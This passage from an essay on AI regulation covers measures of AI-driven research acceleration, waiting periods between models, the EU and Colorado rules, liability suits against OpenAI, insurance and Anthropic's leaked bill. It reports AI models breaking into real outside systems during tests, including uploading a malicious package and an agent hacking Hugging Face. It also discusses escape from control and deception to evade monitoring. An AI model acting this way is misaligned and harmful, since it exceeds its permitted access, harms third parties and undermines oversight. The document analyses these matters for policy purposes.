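A regulator could look for that point by measuring how much AI contributes to research, or how much faster research has become. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Anthropic's first figures, Claude led 26% of the company's research work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

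That share alone does not determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%, or almost nothing if researchers spent the time they saved checking Claude's work. The share also depends on what counts as leading a project.

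OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to customers. A company could therefore raise its average success rate by giving its agents more monitoring, or lower it by giving them harder work.

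Other figures are much larger. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reported that, on a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude went from making the code about three times as fast to making it 52 times as fast in a year. But overall progress also depends on the slowest steps. If writing code took half of researchers' time and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would become only about 1.8 times as fast.

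METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure the overall effect. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3.

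The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

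Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could defeat the purpose of a speed limit. A government inspector could read the evidence in confidence, but the public would still have to trust the inspector.

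Even with full access, a rule that depended on a doubling of speed would be hard to apply. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In that version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the true factor was above two. Both descriptions were defensible, but a company facing a legal trigger at two would have a strong reason to choose the lower one.

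Anthropic's safety policy already contains triggers of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and thought that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by the autumn.

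A company's measured acceleration also depends on the starting point. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster. A slow company could double its speed and still be behind a fast company that had not accelerated.

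### A waiting period between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. This rule avoids measuring research speed. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

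The company can keep working with its older models during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, then

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
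| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule is therefore a small burden while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a larger one as self-improvement increases. It also limits how many generations a company can go through in a year when each model helps to build the next. However fast the models worked, the maximum would be four with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait.

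Days are easy to count, but an inspector must also know when the waiting period begins and what the company may do during it. A company could keep training a model indefinitely and use unfinished versions for research. It could release six small improvements and argue that none was significant enough to trigger the wait. Or it could assign the new model to safety research or customer service and use the results to improve its next model. Records of which staff and programs used the model would reveal much of this, and Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have access similar to employees'. The evaluators would still have to judge what counts as a significant advance, which raises the same problems as capability scores.

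Time is only indirectly tied to risk. Waiting two weeks makes a dangerous model safer only if somebody uses the time to find the danger and can act on it. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. If a company already spends ten days testing a model before its researchers may use it, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that by 84 days if research stopped completely during each wait. If each new model doubled the speed of research and the company kept using its old models during the waits, the delay would be only 42 days.

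Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He sees Amodei's offer as slowing down to 85 when the driver should stop. A lower speed makes most crashes less severe, but not a fall into the canyon. The comparison is persuasive if Häggström is right that continuing leads to a disaster that extra weeks of testing cannot prevent.

Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely if they have enough time, and that stopping completely is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right, a wait long enough for real testing could be valuable. But Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors are guaranteed to do the same, so for now the wait for its models is two weeks.

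## What can rules on uses and harms do for AI?

To limit a model's ability or the pace of AI research, officials need some way to rate the model. They look instead at what people do with it under a use-based rule, and at the harm it does under an outcome-based rule.

A single model can draft a wedding speech, summarise a contract and rank applicants for a job. The speech is harmless, and employment law already covers much of what could go wrong with the ranking. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). For example, a model asked to write an email telling customers to check their accounts can't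 determine whether the email is fraudulent, because that depends on whether its link leads to the bank or to a thief.

Existing regulators already know many of the harms. A banking regulator has seen lenders deny loans for illegal reasons, and can recognize this without knowing how much compute went into a lender's software. The privacy group EPIC also writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption."

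### How the EU sorts uses

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by use, although it also sets a compute threshold for the most powerful models. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Kind of use | Examples | What the law requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | Eight bans since February 2025, two more since 2 December 2026 |
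| High-risk, stand-alone | Ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers | Risk controls, testing, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, part of a product | AI in medical devices or lifts | Similar duties, alongside product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Needing disclosure | Chatbots, image generators | Tell users they are dealing with AI, or mark the output | August 2026, with extra time for older generators to mark output |
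| Other | Spam filters, video games | No special duties | – |

Several of these dates come from an amendment, the AI Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The new bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Leaseurope reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Older image and text generators had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output in machine-readable form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

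Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to work out how the software could harm people, check that its training data suit the purpose and test its accuracy. The software must keep logs and let the employer override its rankings. Most providers of stand-alone systems will certify their own compliance, but they must monitor the system after selling it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These rules are largely management-based. The Act requires the company to control the risk of unfair rankings but sets no limit on how many rankings can be unfair.

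Companies can game rules based on use, just as they can game numerical thresholds. A company might call its product a tool for tidying CVs, which the Act can exempt as a narrow procedural task, even if employers use the results to choose whom to interview. The Act tries to prevent this by always treating software that profiles people for a listed use as high-risk. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool can also take on the provider's duties, but officials can enforce those duties only if they find out that, for example, a manager has been pasting CVs into the chatbot.

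Because the EU postponed the high-risk rules, nobody yet knows how well they work. *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the EU did not roll back any rules already in force, and European laws on data protection and discrimination still apply to hiring software.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI before it took effect. The law would have required companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that helped make important decisions about them. The state delayed its start from February 2026 to June, and the law met industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to growing worries about overregulation.

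Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026. It will apply from January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Companies must tell people about the software, keep records and provide for human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The legislature dropped the requirement to assess a system's impact and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, the duty to prevent discrimination. Other laws still forbid discrimination.

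Dropping the assessments matters because discrimination often shows up only when many decisions are compared. Suppose a program screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women for a job and passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The women's pass rate is two-thirds of the men's. An assessment could reveal this before any employer relied on the program. Under the new law, a rejected woman can learn that software influenced the decision and ask a person to review it, but her own file won't show the disparity. To find it, somebody would have to obtain the company's records and compare the pass rates.

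### What a victim has to prove

Outcome-based law doesn't need a list of uses. To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer, and that this caused them a loss. Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct, so the victim has to show that a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, caused the injury. American courts are still working out when a chatbot counts as a product.

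Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Florida's suit against OpenAI cites chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Such logs are better evidence than a radiation victim usually has, because they record what the chatbot wrote and when. But they can't show whether the attacker would have carried out the shooting without the chatbot. A developer can also argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for somebody else's decision to commit a crime.

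Proving that a model caused harm is harder when several sources contributed. If a terrorist consulted two companies' models and a textbook, and any one of them would have been enough, each company can point out that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts can handle this, for example by asking whether each source was a substantial factor in the attack, but the result is hard to predict.

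The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, makes some compensation claims easier. It treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume that point once the victim shows it is likely.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

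On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They relied mainly on consumer protection law, which generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public, without having to prove that its product caused a particular death.

The main charge against OpenAI is that it called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

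OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Florida had sued in June, adding claims of negligence and product liability. Nine state courts may therefore judge similar conduct, and they could disagree about how safe a chatbot must be. Montana's drivers faced a milder version of this problem when patrolmen disagreed about what speed was reasonable.

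The threat of liability may already have changed OpenAI's behaviour. In August, after Florida and several families had sued, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. OpenAI may have had other reasons, and the new version came nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

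Some of the states' demands go well beyond past harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they seek to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a judge agreed, a consumer protection case would limit AI research. The judge would have to decide what counts as a self-improving model and what counts as proof of alignment, with much less technical help than a specialist agency would have.

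### Harm before anyone uses the product

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

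A rule on commercial uses would have missed the break-ins that happened during Anthropic's model tests, because no customer was using the models to hire staff or approve loans. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on sale, but this exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be simulated, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply to them. A rule on commercial uses could also miss a thief who steals an unreleased model, or a company that uses one only for its own AI research.

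Legislators could add testing to the list of regulated uses. But every AI developer tests its models, including students working on laptops, so officials would need a way to identify the dangerous tests. California's SB 53 uses training compute to do this, and requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Liability does cover a break-in during a test, because a company can owe damages for negligence whether or not it was selling anything. But the damages may be small. If the victim spends $50,000 cleaning up its servers, a court will award roughly that amount, even if the same mistake with a more capable model could have cost billions. The proposal in Noema was meant for cases like this. It would charge developers for uninsurable risks when smaller, related harms occur. Criminal law may not help much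 either, since hacking offences usually require that a person intended the intrusion.

Duties to report incidents can reveal a problem sooner than a lawsuit would. Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts if a model uses it to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so a similar break-in that injured nobody might not qualify. Anthropic published its cases anyway. A reporting law should cover such near misses because they are some of the best evidence about disasters that have not happened yet.

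### Damage that no company could pay for

If AI causes a large enough disaster, even a very valuable company may be what economists call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that analysts expected OpenAI to be worth up to $1 trillion. At the $9 million per death that Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, $1 trillion would cover about 111,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $9 trillion. The company would also be worth much less once investors learned it was responsible.

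Compulsory insurance would make more money available. American nuclear law requires each plant to have $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. If five AI developers each had to contribute $100 billion, the pool would hold $500 billion, only an eighteenth of the cost of the pandemic.

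Insurers can inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But they usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed linking the amount of compulsory cover to a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The cover would then match the danger more closely, but developers would save money by scoring low. The tests would therefore need the same protection against gaming as a legal limit on ability. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI, as they did with leaking houses in New Zealand. The government would then have to provide the insurance or stop uninsured developers from working.

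### Anthropic's leaked bill

Regulators could also ask a court to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

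The bill is a hybrid. Its numbers describe the harm rather than the model, and a judge decides whether the harm is imminent enough to justify an order. The bill therefore wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient, and it could cover a model before anyone bought it. Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

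Critics thought the government would rarely be able to use this power. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider how leaving the model alone might harm the public.

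The word "imminent" could cause trouble even with an impartial judge. Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage in the next year. The expected loss is $50 billion, so blocking the model until its developer improved the safeguards would be well worth it if that cost $5 billion. But a judge could reasonably decide that a disaster with a 5% chance of happening was not imminent, even though doctors who screen for breast cancer may follow up a chance that small.

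Critics also worried about the evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. New Zealand had a similar experience with private building certifiers. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would not let the department set such standards, even later. It would also override several state laws on advanced AI. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

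Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had some reason to worry, since in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare. Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to the government's handling of urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a court can stop a workplace danger at once, before the employer has been notified. Mowshowitz wanted AI models to be withdrawn first and argued over afterwards too. A developer wrongly ordered to withdraw a model would lose some weeks of sales, but the harm from wrongly refusing to halt one could be impossible to reverse.

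Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws and said the risk thresholds, which came from California law, probably needed further review. He also said the draft preserved companies' liability under state common law.

### Liability as well as regulation

Anthropic's position on liability has changed. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes a 2024 letter, attributed to the company, that asked California to concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of enforcing precautions beforehand. By November 2026, Amodei rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety and called for regulation "*in addition to* existing product liability rules, not either alone" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also thought that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from being sued,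 and that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than Congress.

Amodei's reasoning applies to the test incidents and the trillion-dollar disaster, which use-based rules and liability handle badly. Keeping liability alongside regulation also gives a company a reason to fix dangers that officials have missed.

But Amodei would make companies pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care, and would divide responsibility according to fault, as New Zealand's building bill would. Suppose a criminal uses a poorly protected model to do $1 billion of damage, and a court finds the criminal 90% at fault and the developer 10%. The developer would owe $100 million. If safeguards that would have prevented the attack cost $200 million, the developer would have saved $100 million by leaving them out.
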